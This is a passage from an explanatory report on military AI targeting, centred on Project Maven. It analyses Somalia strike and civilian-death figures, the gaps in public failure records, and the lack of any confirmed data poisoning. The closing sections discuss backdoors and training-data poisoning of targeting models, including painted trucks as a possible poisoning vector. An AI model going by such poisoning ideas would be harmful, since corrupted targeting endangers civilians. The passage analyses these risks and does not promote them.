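The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets, faster. Software could therefore increase total harm without making any single strike less accurate.

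The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The two shares are about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). They differ by about 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

Other changes could explain the rest. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The looser rules would likely increase both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

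The dates also make the comparison harder. The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so they already covered more than a third of the "before" period. The special forces initially disconnected Maven, so strikes in the first weeks or months of the "after" period may have been carried out without it.

The records also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in how researchers collect reports can alter the count even if the strikes themselves don't change. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars attributes too many strikes to the United States, but the entries it disputes come from later years.

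A stronger design would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison because the list of strikes that used Maven remains classified (Shabibi, 2026). The central claim of *Maven's dawn* is therefore only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, not that Maven increased harm.

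Claims that Maven saves lives are hard to verify for the same reason. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed delays in the project for a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Because the strike did not use Maven, it cannot show whether better software would have recognized the civilians or only identified their car as a vehicle.

### Failures without a total

Reports like these can show that a failure occurred, but seldom how often such failures happen. Suppose outsiders learn of three misidentified vehicles in a year. If the software examined 1,000 vehicles that year, its error rate was at least 0.3%, and if it examined 100,000, at least 0.003%. The true rate could be far higher in either case, because outsiders hear of only some errors.

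News reports will cover false alarms that led to deaths more often than missed targets, because a strike on a school leaves witnesses, satellite images and grieving families, while a tank that the software overlooks leaves no public trace. Both sides in a war also choose which videos to release.

Finding the cause is harder, because an investigator would need the original image, the model version, its confidence score and a record of what the operator saw. In Minab, outsiders had none of these, and the public explanation shifted from AI to human records and then to a combination of the two. For the painted trucks, it is not even clear that a system failed, because the photographs show only that the Russians thought the paint was worth trying.

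### No confirmed poisoning

No confirmed case of data poisoning in a fielded targeting system seems to be public. The Defense One article on the Air Force classifier warns that an adversary could exploit such weaknesses by feeding a system false data, but it describes no attack. The stale record in Minab was also false data, but it was in a target database, not a training library, and neglect explains it without any adversary. When DARPA announced SABER, it likewise said that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings.

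The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that poisoning has not happened. An error caused by a backdoor would look like an ordinary mistake unless someone examined the model and its training images, and few investigations of military failures are likely to go that far. A military that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, since an announcement would tell the attacker that the backdoor no longer worked.

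Russia could use painted trucks to poison training data, because a developer who retrains a detector on images of striped trucks is training it on an appearance that Russia chose. Nothing public suggests that Russia has tried this.
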